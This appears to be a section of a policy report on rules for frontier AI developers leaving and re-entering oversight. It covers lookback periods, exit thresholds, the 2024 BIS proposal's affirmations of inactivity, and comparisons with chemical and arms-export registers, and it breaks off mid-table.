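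Stripchat, Pornhub and XVideos all reported user numbers below the threshold in 2024, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, but Pornhub and XVideos were still on the Commission's list in November 2026. The list puts Pornhub above 45 million users, by the Commission's own determination, and XVideos at 160 million. Requiring an uninterrupted year below the threshold at least prevents one low report from releasing a platform.

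A one-year lookback period may be enough for a website, which has users every month, but it is a poor model for training runs, which may be more than a year apart. The chemical treaty is more useful because it sets the period according to the hazard. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, the inspection rule covers only the previous calendar year, according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it covers the previous three. A government joining the treaty also had to make a one-time declaration of any site that had made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946. A frontier AI law could similarly use a longer lookback period for a developer whose model had shown dangerous capabilities in testing than for one whose model had only used a lot of compute.

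### Fitting the period to the gap between runs

Developers rarely publish the dates of their training runs, so outsiders have to work from release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026) describes it as the first model the company had trained from scratch in more than a year. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the gap was about 14 months. The next gap may have been much shorter. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September 2026, less than five months after GPT-5.5. However, a new release does not always involve a new large run.

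The average gap between models is shorter still, at roughly four months in the OpenAI data that Cotra and Denain discuss, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. That count probably includes models below 10^26 operations. The chart in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) also includes an internal model, so counting only public releases would give a different figure.

A drafter should base the lookback period on the longest gap between qualifying runs, not the average. A six-month period is longer than the average gap of four months, but if OpenAI carried out no other qualifying run between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, that period would have released it for about eight of those 14 months, even though it was clearly still a frontier AI company in 2025. A 12-month period would have released it for about two. OpenAI may well have carried out another qualifying run, since the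 state laws count later reinforcement learning towards a model's total.

The lookback period also needs a margin beyond the longest gap, because a run can be delayed when chips arrive late or an experiment fails. Adding 50% to the 14-month gap gives 21 months, which happens to equal the seven quarters in the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Rounding up to 24 months makes the period easier to administer and leaves a little more room.

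That figure is based on one rich company, OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with $141 million at MiniMax. Developers with less money probably wait longer between large runs, and they are also the most likely to be near an exit threshold. But gaps between runs may be shrinking across the industry, in which case 24 months will soon be longer than necessary.

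A regulator could settle the length of the lookback period by having every covered developer report the dates on which each qualifying run began and ended. Every two years, it could list the gaps between runs, exclude developers that never trained again, and check whether the lookback period still exceeded the longest remaining gap. It would then need the power to change the period. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but it fixes the lookback period at 36 months in the statute. A law could instead start at 24 months and let the regulator choose any period between 18 and 36 months.

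### How far below the entry threshold

A lookback period deals with a measure that drops away and returns, but revenue near a threshold tends to hover. Take a frontier developer with revenue of $480 million, $520 million, $490 million and $530 million in four successive years. Under the state laws, each year's revenue determines whether the developer is large in the following year, so it would be not large, then large, then not large, then large again. Each change would start or stop the duties of the large tier. With an exit threshold of $400 million, it would enter the tier once and stay. Northmere's revenue halves in a single year, so it would leave in January 2030 with or without the lower exit threshold.

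US investment advisers have had a buffer of this kind for years. The SEC regulates the larger advisers and the states regulate most of the smaller ones. In 2010 Congress raised the dividing line from $25 million to $100 million of client assets. The SEC at first proposed dropping its existing buffer and relying on testing each adviser once a year. Several advisers and trade groups objected. One adviser had been only a few million dollars above $100 million for three years, and a few bad market days could push it below. Another had seen its assets fall by more than 25 per cent between October 2008 and March 2009.

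The objectors suggested buffers of $80–100 million, $90–100 million, $85–115 million and $100–120 million. The SEC chose $90–110 million. An adviser may register with the SEC at $100 million, must register at $110 million, and need not withdraw until it falls below $90 million. These figures were still in force in January 2025, according to the text at FindLaw. The SEC's January 2026 proposal to redefine small firms would not change the registration thresholds, according to Free Writings Perspectives' *SEC Proposes Updates to Small Entity Definitions for Funds and Advisers* (2026).

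Suppose an adviser reports assets of $95 million, $105 million, $112 million, $96 million and $88 million in successive years, and no special exemption applies. It stays with its state regulator in the first year and may choose between the state and the SEC in the second. It must register with the SEC in the third year and may remain there in the fourth. After the fifth report, it must withdraw within 180 days of the end of its financial year. It has moved to the SEC once and back once. Under a single threshold of $100 million, it would have moved to the SEC a year earlier and left a year earlier, and a recovery to $101 million would have returned it to the SEC.

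The SEC kept the buffer at 20 per cent of the threshold and judged this wide enough for ordinary market movements or the loss of a client or two. It would not cover a crash that cut an adviser's assets by a quarter. An adviser with $110 million would fall to $82.5 million and would have to leave if the loss lasted until its yearly report. Two commenters had raised the idea of rolling averages, one over 12 months and the other over three years, for valuing assets in a one-off filing. The SEC instead let advisers choose a valuation date within 90 days of that filing.

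Its figures also show how to estimate the number of firms a buffer would keep under oversight. In April 2011, 244 of roughly 11,500 registered advisers managed between $90 million and $100 million. The lower half of the buffer could therefore keep about 2 per cent of registered advisers under the SEC that would otherwise have left. An AI regulator could make the same count, or simply list the companies, since there are so few frontier developers.

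An investment adviser that leaves SEC oversight usually passes to a state regulator, so releasing one too early does limited harm. A frontier developer that leaves the large tier keeps only a few duties, so an AI law should place the whole buffer between entry and exit below the $500 million entry threshold. Raising the entry threshold to $550 million, as the SEC's approach would suggest, would delay oversight of growing companies. An exit threshold of $400 million is a reasonable place to start, but the 20 per cent gap comes from finance. Frontier developers' revenues have mostly been rising, so there is little evidence yet of how far they fall in an ordinary bad year.

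A buffer helps much less with training runs, because a developer's compute can drop below any exit threshold from one run to the next. It helps only when a developer keeps training models at a slightly smaller scale. For example, if the entry threshold is 10^26 operations and the exit threshold is 5 × 10^25, a company that once trained a frontier model and now trains a new model every year with 8 × 10^25 operations would remain covered.

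## Requiring affirmations of inactivity, and what they cost

A lookback period sets how long a developer must be inactive before it leaves oversight, but the regulator still needs a way to learn of that inactivity. An affirmation of inactivity is a signed statement that the developer carried out no covered activity in a stated period and plans none. The most complete design for AI is section 702.7, a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The rule never took effect, so no company has filed an affirmation under it, but later drafters may well copy its text, including its faults.

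### The 2024 proposal

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Bullock (2024) explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that governments had mostly used this power for one-off surveys. A company's part in such a survey ends once it has answered, but the 2024 rule would have created a continuing duty, so BIS had to decide when that duty would stop.

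Conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered the duty, as would "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large computing cluster. Planning to do either within six months also counted. A large computing cluster meant a group of linked machines that can together perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and exchange data at more than 300 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

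A company with any such activity would have emailed BIS on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing what it planned for the next six months. Because each quarterly filing would have covered six months, a company that planned early enough would have reported each run twice before starting it. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the weights, the results of safety tests and anything else it considered relevant. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

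The proposal rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Biden administration had not published a final rule by then, and a general freeze on new regulations then stopped the proposal pending review, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*. BIS had still not adopted it eighteen months later, when Part 702 of the federal code ended at section 702.6 (eCFR, *Title 15*, as of 20 July 2026). An executive order from June 2026 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models either, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

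Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, and a statute would have remained in force after the order was revoked.

### Seven quarters of affirmations

After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have had to affirm that on each of the next seven quarterly dates. It could then have stopped filing until it had new activity. Mayer Brown (2024) describes the seven affirmations as the way to end the notification duty.

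Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. A company reports on 15 April 2025 that it plans a large training run, then drops the plan in May. It owes affirmations on these dates:

- 15 July and 15 October 2025
- 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October 2026
- 15 January 2027

Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) warns clients that a single report commits them to all seven affirmations, so a company can spend 21 months filing for a run that never happened. Any new notification also restarts the count. If a company that has filed three affirmations reports another plan on 15 April 2026, those three no longer count, and it must file seven more from 15 July 2026 to 15 January 2028.

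Restarting the count makes sense after a real training run, but restarting it after a cancelled plan mainly discourages companies from disclosing tentative plans, which a six-month forecast should reveal. A drafter could let a company resume the count where it left off if the company withdraws the plan in writing and declares that it used no compute on it.

The proposal also leaves unclear what happens when a company misses a filing. Suppose a company misses the fourth of its seven affirmations but files the rest. The duty to affirm covers only the seven quarters after the notification, which suggests that it has ended. But the clause that releases a company from further filing requires affirmations for seven consecutive quarters, which this company hasn't made. A simple fix would be to give the company 30 days to file the missing affirmation and restart the count if it doesn't.

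### What the company would be affirming

BIS described the affirmation differently in the preamble and in the rule itself, so a company could truthfully make one version but not the other. Under the preamble, a company that had stopped would affirm "no additions, updates, or changes to the information in the last report." Under the rule, it would affirm that it had no applicable activities, meaning no large training run and no new cluster.

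| What happened in the quarter | Can it affirm no applicable activities? | Can it affirm no changes? |
|---|---|---|
| The company did nothing and its weights stayed where they were | yes | yes |
| It trained nothing but moved its weights to another firm's servers | yes | no |
| It continued a large run exactly as already reported | no | yes |
| It began a new large run | no | no |

The second row matters most for exit. Moving the weights can greatly change the risk of theft, and BIS would not learn of the move under the rule's wording. The third row shows why the preamble's wording would not work alone, since a company in the middle of training could file a statement of no change. Courts generally give a regulation's text priority over its preamble, so the rule's wording would probably have prevailed.

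The preamble and the rule also differ on the period a filing covers. In the preamble, a filing covers a company's activities during the quarter as well as its plans, but the rule requires companies to list only planned activities. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the affirmation covers both conduct and plans. That reading is sensible, but the rule does not specify the period an affirmation covers.

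Northmere finishes training in August 2027. If filings cover only present and planned activity, its first affirmation of inactivity is due on 15 October 2027 and its last on 15 April 2029. If filings also cover the past quarter, the October filing must report the summer's training, so the affirmations start and end three months later, on 15 January 2028 and 15 July 2029. In either case, Northmere would affirm inactivity throughout 2028, its best year for sales, and stop filing about two years before it deletes the model.

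### Keeping the cluster and the weights

The possession trigger in President Biden's order covered anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. In the rule, "possess" became "coming into possession of", which describes an event rather than a continuing state. A company comes into possession of a cluster once, when it takes delivery. If it then runs the cluster for five years without expanding it, it has no applicable activity in any later quarter unless it trains a large model.

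Lawyers and trade groups read the rule inconsistently. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) quotes the narrower words but describes a duty to report possession. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked BIS whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported. Two technology trade groups asked the same question about both models and clusters, in CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

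Under the rule's wording, a company that keeps both its cluster and its weights can affirm inactivity. Possession of weights was never a trigger. BIS planned to ask who held them, but only after a company had notified it of some other activity, so it would not have sent these questions to a company that only affirmed inactivity. BIS could still have sent that company a separate survey.

A company with a large cluster and a frontier model can start training again within days, whereas one that has sold its machines and deleted its model would need many months. CCIA asked BIS to let companies with nothing new to report affirm "continued operation" instead of filing a detailed report. The group wanted to reduce paperwork, but a separate affirmation of continued operation would also improve an exit rule. One form could cover companies that have started nothing new but still run a model or cluster,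 and another could cover companies that have really stopped because they no longer have either.

The cluster trigger would also have missed many developers. Northmere uses 2 × 10^26 operations over seven months, an average of about 1.1 × 10^19 per second. Even if its machines achieve only 40% of their rated speed, their combined rating is about 2.7 × 10^19, roughly a quarter of the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggests in a footnote that 10^19 might be a better threshold, because a cluster of that size could train a 10^26-operation model in roughly three months.

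### Runs that fall between filing dates

A company could affirm on 15 July that it plans no training, change its mind on 20 July and finish a run before 15 October. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, warned in its comments that under quarterly reporting, developers might be tempted to start risky runs just after filing. MIRI (2024) proposed that a company should tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if it decides on an unplanned run above the threshold. It also wanted BIS to base the interval between reports on the typical length of a large run.

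The length of the run matters because a filing that covers only present and planned activity can miss a short one. If a company decides on a run after its last filing and starts on a random day, the chance that the run is still under way on the next filing date is

d / D

where d is the length of the run and D is the interval between filings, both in days. If d is at least as long as D, the run always spans a filing date.

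| Length of run | Quarterly filing | Six-monthly filing | Yearly filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 30 days | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 212 days, like Northmere's | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Companies choose when to start training runs, so one that wanted to hide a 30-day run could start it the morning after filing. More frequent filing would shorten the runs a company could hide this way, but it could still hide some. If each affirmation instead covers every day since the last one, the company must either disclose the run at the next filing or lie about it. The regulator might still learn of the run three months late, so MIRI's one-week notice is also needed.

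A one-week notice would also make an affirmation more useful between filing dates. In March, a regulator could then rely on Northmere's affirmation of 15 January, because Northmere would have had to report any change in its plans.

### What filing costs

BIS estimated that its rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Dividing the hours among 15 companies gives about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarterly filing. Because 15 is the maximum number of companies, 333 hours is the lowest average consistent with the estimate; with five companies, the average would be 1,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce instead treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to need.

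All three trade groups considered the estimate too low. The Chamber said a report would involve the staff who run the computers, build the models and test them, as well as business teams that forecast customers' demand, and lawyers. It asked for yearly filing, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted either yearly or six-monthly reports. None of the three published its own figure for the hours. Among developers, Anthropic asked for six-monthly reports and more time to answer questions, according to Bullock, but neither it nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

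Other groups wanted BIS to get more information, or to get it sooner. The Future of Life Institute asked for fuller quarterly reports and for notice within a week when a model showed unforeseen dangerous abilities. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommends extra reports outside the quarterly schedule to catch sudden breakthroughs. MIRI thought quarterly filing was generally appropriate, provided that BIS also required one-week notice. The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule as it stood and called the costs minimal compared with those of developing large models or running clusters.

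Much of this dispute concerns active developers, whose reports need input from many technical teams and whose answers may change every quarter. A dormant company has no new tests or training plans to report. BIS did not estimate the cost of an affirmation separately, but the rule would have required only an email. The Center for AI Policy's comparison with development costs doesn't apply to a company that has stopped developing models.

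Suppose that a careful affirmation takes 20 hours, mostly spent checking with affiliates and cloud providers, and that each hour costs $200. Seven affirmations over 21 months would cost a company $28,000. A year of quarterly filing would cost $16,000, compared with the $2 million a year assumed earlier for a full set of duties. Under the earlier test, with a $1 billion loss from an incident, quarterly affirmations are worth requiring if they lower the annual chance of an incident by at least one in 62,500. If the work took ten times as long, the threshold would be one in 6,250. Nobody has measured how much affirmations lower that chance, but even a very small reduction would justify their cost.

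Moving a dormant company from quarterly to yearly filing would cut its affirmations from eight to two over a 24-month lookback period and save at most $24,000. The saving would probably be smaller, since each yearly affirmation would cover four times as long. Yearly filing would also let a company go up to a year without signing anything about its activities. Even with quarterly filing, 15 dormant companies would send BIS only 60 short statements a year, which would add little to the large amounts of information CCIA worried BIS would have to review quickly.

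The trade groups' case for less frequent reporting is therefore much stronger for active developers than for dormant ones. A law could let active developers send detailed reports every six months and still require quarterly affirmations from a company that is trying to leave. For a 24-month lookback period, that company would need eight affirmations instead of seven. A company that has completed the period could file less often, if it had to file at all.

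### What to put in the affirmation

The form should state two periods. The first runs from the day after the previous filing to the day of this one, so that every day is covered. The second covers plans for the six months after filing. "Plan" needs a definition, because a company can always claim it had not yet made a final decision. A reserved cluster, an approved budget or a signed contract for a large run would each be reasonable evidence of a plan.

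The company should then affirm specific facts instead of a general conclusion that it is inactive. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, without explaining whether successive stages count as one run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training and 6 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning might have called them two runs, each below the threshold, although the model's total was 1.4 × 10^26. On the form, the company should state each model's total compute and any compute added since the last filing. It should also state whether it still holds frontier model weights, because that will affect which duties continue after it exits. MIRI proposed that companies report when they sell or dispose of computing hardware and who receives it, which would show whether a company had given up its cluster or only moved it to a friendly firm.

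Affirmations need a separate entry for affiliates. BIS's rule included the foreign branches of American companies but, as Winston & Strawn note, did not mention subsidiaries. An American subsidiary would have had to file for itself. A subsidiary incorporated and located abroad appears to fall outside the rule, so its parent could have affirmed inactivity while the subsidiary trained a model. The signatory should answer for every company under common control and for any training those companies pay contractors to do.

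BIS did not specify who should send the email. Its older survey rules describe an authorised official certifying that the answers are complete and correct to the best of that person's knowledge. This assurance is weak if the official has not asked anyone. It would be stronger if a senior officer with authority over the computing budget signed it, after written confirmation from the heads of research and finance. If the company has dissolved, whoever now controls the weights or the remaining assets should sign.

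On 15 January 2028, Northmere's affirmation might contain these entries:

| Item | Northmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Period | 16 October 2027 to 15 January 2028; plans to 15 July 2028 |
| Training | no new frontier model; 3 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning on the existing one |
| Computers | owns no large cluster; rents from two named providers |
| Weights | holds one frontier model, now on sale; added a second copy in December |
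| Plans | no large run; no reserved computers or approved budget for one |
| Affiliates | one subsidiary, which trained nothing |
| Signatory | chief executive, after confirmation from the heads of research and finance |

This statement plainly shows that the company still has something left, and the regulator can see that without a long report. The form should leave out the exact location of the weights, which MIRI counts among the most sensitive information a developer can give. SIIA also objected to sending sensitive details by email, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. A secure portal would work for the few details that the regulator needs but should not publish.

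A false affirmation needs a penalty of its own. Under the older survey rules, BIS can issue a subpoena for missing answers, and a court can impose a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both for a wilful failure to comply. BIS added no separate penalty in section 702.7, and Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule would have much effect. General federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency, but it is hard to prove what the signatory knew. A law could set a small daily fine for late affirmations, as New York does for missing disclosure statements, and a much larger fine for false ones if the signatory knew they were false or made no reasonable effort to check them. A false affirmation should also restart the lookback period, so that the company gains no time from it.

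The regulator also needs records to check the affirmation against. For a company that rents computers, these include the providers' invoices and job logs. For a company that owns a cluster, they include a chip inventory and a record of how much of the cluster's time went to training. A cluster at the proposal's threshold, achieving 40% of its rated speed, would need about 29 days to complete 10^26 operations. Daily logs would clearly show a run of that length, which is almost a third of a quarter.

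Some of the evidence should come from outside the company, since a company that lies on the form can also alter its own logs. The Future of Life Institute proposed a national register of large groups of advanced chips, partly to check what companies report. It also proposed a confidential reporting channel for employees, and IAPS proposed a voluntary one for employees and third parties. An employee who had worked on a secret training run would know that the affirmation was false.

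The company should keep its records for as long as a prosecution for a false affirmation is possible. For most federal crimes that is five years, so Northmere would keep the records supporting an affirmation of 15 July 2029 until July 2034.

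## Keeping an inactive register and handling a return

When a company has filed all its affirmations of inactivity, the regulator could mark its entry in the register inactive instead of deleting it, so that the company wouldn't look like a new one if it later came back. Most of the company's duties would stop, but it would have to give notice before resuming. American and European regulators already do this for chemicals, and the US government handles lapsed arms exporters more loosely, through yearly renewal and back fees.

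### Sorting 86,000 chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemical substances that companies make, import or process in the United States. By 2018 the inventory listed more than 86,000, and the agency did not know which ones anyone still used. Congress had ordered the agency to find out in its 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

Under EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Requirements* (2017), manufacturers and importers had 180 days to report the listed substances they had made or imported between 21 June 2006 and 21 June 2016. Companies that only processed chemicals could also report, until October 2018. One report per substance was enough, so a company with a receipt for someone else's report did not have to file its own. The agency also counted a substance as active if recent filings showed that someone was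 making it, and nearly all other listed substances became inactive.

The agency received more than 90,000 responses. It found that 40,655 of the 86,228 listed substances, or 47 per cent, were active (EPA, 2019). The other 45,573 were inactive, a figure that Arnold & Porter's *EPA Takes Action Under TSCA* (2019) also gives. Since 5 August 2019, companies have had to notify the agency before they make, import or process an inactive substance.

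EPA forecast that the first year would cost manufacturers $3.09 million, processors $75.8 million and the agency $3.62 million. Spread over ten years, the total was $9.7 million to $11.8 million a year, depending on the discount rate. Almost all the processors' cost was for reading the rule. The agency expected 283,993 processing firms to spend about three hours each working out what the rule required, and only 100 of them to file anything. An AI law with a clear threshold should avoid most of this expense, because few companies will be unsure whether they have trained a frontier model.

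Running the register has been much cheaper. The agency had forecast notices from 20 firms a year. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(b) Reporting Requirements for TSCA Inventory Notifications* later estimated 83 notices a year from 57 firms, costing the firms about $20,000 a year and the agency $265,000, or roughly $240 and $3,200 per notice. Even if a yearly filing from an inactive AI developer cost a regulator as much as one of these notices, 30 such developers would cost it less than $100,000 a year.

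Few inactive substances become active again. According to EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*, the inventory had grown to 86,862 substances by July 2025, of which 42,578 were active. The other 44,284 were inactive, 1,289 fewer than in 2019, a fall of just under 3 per cent in more than six years.

The filing rules put some companies' trade secrets at risk. Some companies did not have to report a substance as active, because the agency already knew that it was, but they still had to file a form to keep its identity confidential, and several missed this requirement. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive); Reopening of the Reporting Period* (2021) describes a small family business that had relied on a single speciality chemical for more than half a century and warned that disclosure would probably force it to close. In 2019 the agency had told companies that it could not accept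 late corrections, because the statute limited the filing period, but in 2021 it reopened filing for 60 days, for confidentiality claims only.

An AI regulator could easily cause the same confusion if a change of status also ended the protection of confidential safety documents. When the regulator marks a developer inactive, it should send the developer a list of everything that changes, and the law should allow time to correct mistakes.

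### Notice or review

The form for reviving an inactive chemical is short. It identifies the company and the substance, gives the date when work should begin, and includes an official's signed certification that the company intends to start within 90 days. Companies may not file earlier than that because EPA had found that plans reported further ahead were more likely to change. But there is no minimum notice period, because a notice takes effect on the day EPA receives it, according to the agency's *TSCA Inventory Notice of Activity Form B Questions and Answers* (2019). A company can therefore file on Monday and start production on Tuesday.

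One commenter asked for at least 90 days' notice so EPA could assess the chemical first. EPA replied that Congress had not given it the power to make anyone wait.

The agency later used a different power to impose a waiting period for some chemicals. In January 2024 it finalised a rule for 329 inactive PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, some of which can harm health. Anyone who wants to bring one back into use must give the agency 90 days' notice and wait for it to finish a review. EPA's *Per- and Poly-fluoroalkyl Chemical Substances Designated as Inactive on the TSCA Inventory* (2024) explains that without the rule, companies could have restarted before the agency had any chance to assess the risks.

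The agency proposed the rule on 26 January 2023, and five weeks later it received an ordinary restart notice for one of the chemicals. The notice did not exempt the company from review, because any use that began after the proposal date counted as new. A company that had started production would have to stop when the rule took effect and apply for a review. A notice for another PFAS had arrived in October 2022, before the proposal, and the rule did not cover that chemical. A legislature that tightens its rules for returning AI developers could set a similar cut-off date. Otherwise, inactive developers may rush to return under the old rules.

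A review costs far more than a notice. EPA put the cost of applying at about $26,900 for a large company and $11,200 for a small one. A review can also take much longer than planned. The agency has 90 days to review a new chemical, extendable to 180, but the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, counted 409 of 446 active cases past the 90-day mark in January 2026. More than 300 had taken over a year. These figures are for new chemicals, not revived ones. The trade body wants faster approvals, but Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) also reports that the agency is falling further behind its deadlines.

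A compulsory review on return would hold returning AI developers to a stricter rule than companies that had never stopped, because none of the three state laws requires an active developer to get approval for a training run. A developer that might want to train again would then do better to stay active on paper. Requiring only notice is therefore the better general rule. A review might make sense for a stored model that had shown dangerous capabilities in testing, if the law also required one before an active developer released such a model.

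### Setting the volume to zero

In the European Union, companies register the substances they make or import under the REACH regulation, and each registration records a volume. A company that stops making or importing a substance tells the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Under Article 50, as reproduced in REACHOnline's *Title VI*, ECHA then sets the volume to zero and cannot request further information about the substance unless the company gives notice that it has restarted. *Brief Recommendations for Keeping REACH Dossiers Up to Date* (2025), a guide from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body, says companies have three months to report that they have stopped.

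When a company stops manufacturing or importing a substance, its registration stays in the system with the status "inactive". If it stopped for commercial reasons, it can revive the registration by clicking a restart button on the agency's website, according to ECHA's *How do I communicate that I ceased manufacture/import?*. If it stopped after receiving a draft decision about the substance, typically a demand for more tests, its registration also becomes inactive, but it has to submit a new one before it can restart.

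The phrase "no further information" has caused disputes because it does not settle whether companies must still answer requests that the agency has already made. In October 2019 ECHA told a company that it still had to provide information required by an earlier decision, even though it had stopped production. The company replied that the agency had misinterpreted the regulation. In case T-29/22 before the EU's General Court, published by BAILII, a company had stopped production after a fire at a supplier's plant cut off an ingredient. It too argued that the agency could no longer request information. ECHA has also declined to take account of a planned production stop that a company announced in its comments on a draft decision.

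To avoid this argument, an AI law should state that inactive status stops new routine requests but leaves existing ones in force. For example, if a regulator asks a developer on 1 May for safety test results due on 31 May, and the developer becomes inactive on 15 May, it would still owe the results.

REACH's approach would be useful for developers that really have stopped, because they would know that routine questions will end and exactly what would restart them. But a registration that nobody updates goes out of date. If an AI developer returned after five years, its safety framework would describe staff, servers and tests that might no longer exist, so reactivating the old entry should not also reactivate the old framework.

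### Paying for the gap

Companies that make, export, temporarily import or broker defence articles must register with the US State Department and pay a fee, as the State Department (2024) explains in its proposal to raise those fees. They renew their registration every year. The department notifies each company of the fee at least 60 days before its registration expires, and the company applies to renew between 60 and 30 days before that date (eCFR, *§ 122.2 Registration*).

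In 2001 a company could register for up to four years at a time, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The department ended two-year renewals in 2008 (Gibson Dunn, 2008). Yearly renewal means more paperwork, but the department finds out within a year if a company has stopped responding.

A company can leave by not renewing. If it later wants to register again, it owes fees only for the parts of the gap when it was in the business. *Calculating Intermittent Lapse Registration Fees*, from the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), gives the example of a company whose registration lapses at the end of December 2015. The company makes defence articles from March to October 2016, starts again in May 2017 and applies to register in November 2017.

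| Period | Charge |
|---|---|
| January and February 2016 | nothing |
| 12 months from March 2016 | $2,250, though the work lasted eight months |
| May to October 2017 | $1,125, at $187.50 a month |
| the new year of registration | $2,250 |
| total | $5,625 |

These rates predate the January 2025 fee increase, the first in fifteen years, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Increase in Registration Fee Rates Become Effective* (2025). The back fees cover at most five years.

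Charging only for active periods is fair to companies that really stopped, but it does little to deter the others. A company that carried on in secret pays roughly what it would have paid anyway, and only if it admits to the work. Back fees therefore need a penalty alongside them. Suppose a developer should have paid a yearly fee F for n years, and the regulator has a probability q of discovering this if the developer hides it. Admitting it costs nF. Hiding it costs, on average, q × (nF + P), where P is the penalty. Honesty is cheaper if

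P > nF × (1 − q) / q

With a yearly fee of $1 million, a gap of two years and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $8 million. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement would total $730,000 over the same two years. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough. Better records and protection for employees who report secret training can therefore partly replace large fines.

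### The three systems compared

| | US chemical inventory | REACH | US arms exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inactivity begins | nobody reported the substance | the company reports that it has stopped | the company does not renew |
| Notice before return | required, but one day is enough | a restart notice, or sometimes a new registration | a new registration |
| Cost of the gap | no fee for inactive years | no further information requests | fees for active periods only |
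| How information goes stale | revived substances stay active even if nobody makes them | the file stays as it was when the company stopped | a lapsed company files nothing |
| Main protection against cheating | making an inactive substance without notice is illegal | a stop after a draft decision makes return harder | back fees, and a ban on new entities set up to cut fees |

All three would need changes to work for AI. The best combination would use REACH's duty to report a stop, the arms export system's yearly renewal and fees for active periods, and the chemical inventory's duty to give notice before restarting, with a longer notice period.

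### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI register has to require regular confirmation because a developer's entry could be out of date within months. The company might change owners, move to another country, lose its staff, sell its computers or close, and the person who signed its last affirmation might leave. EPA's inventory of chemical substances does not need regular confirmation, because an entry can stay on the inactive list for twenty years and still describe the same molecule.

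Silence from an AI developer is also harder to interpret than silence about a chemical. EPA could safely treat a substance as inactive when nobody reported it, because any company that kept making it without giving notice would then be breaking the law. A developer that stops replying may have closed, forgotten the deadline or started training in secret, so the regulator should investigate instead of assuming it is inactive.

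The chemical inventory has one advantage over a register of companies, which is that anyone who intends to make an inactive substance must give notice, whoever made it before. The state AI laws have no equivalent requirement for a company that buys a frontier model's weights. A register with separate entries for developers and models could close this gap. If Northmere sold its stored model, the model's entry would remain, and the buyer would have to give notice before using it.

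The AI register should not copy EPA's rule on withdrawn notices. If a company notifies EPA that it will revive a chemical and then changes its mind after EPA has updated the list, EPA will not make the chemical inactive again, because other companies may have started producing it in reliance on the update. One developer's active status does not permit others to start work, so the regulator can safely return a developer to inactive status if it cancels its plans before using any compute on them.

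The largest difference is how quickly each can restart. A chemical company may need to order materials and prepare a plant first, which gives others some chance to notice. A developer can rent existing computers, and a cluster at the Commerce Department's proposed threshold could finish a frontier run in about 29 days. If the developer had to give only one day's notice, the model would be finished by the time the regulator had spent a month assigning staff and reading the file. A 90-day review would last about three times as long as the run.

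A developer that has kept its weights can return even faster, by putting the stored model back on sale within hours. In New York, an old model that returns unchanged arguably needs no new transparency report, so unless the developer must give notice, the regulator might learn of the return from the news.

### Rules for inactive status

To qualify, a developer should have completed the lookback period without a large training run, have none planned, and have no frontier model in use by customers or its own staff. It could still store weights but would have to keep them secure. Northmere could not qualify in 2030 because its engineers are still using the model.

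Each public entry should show the developer's status and the date it took effect, such as "inactive since June 2031". This would avoid the confusion that New York's list could cause.

Once a year, the developer should confirm its contact details and owners, say whether it still holds weights, and confirm that it has no plans to resume. The regulator could send a reminder 60 days before the confirmation expires. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator should mark the entry "unconfirmed", contact the owners and ask cloud providers whether the company has been renting computers. It should keep the entry, because deleting it would let a developer escape the notice duty by not responding.

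The notice period should depend on what the developer wants to do:

| Planned step | Notice |
|---|---|
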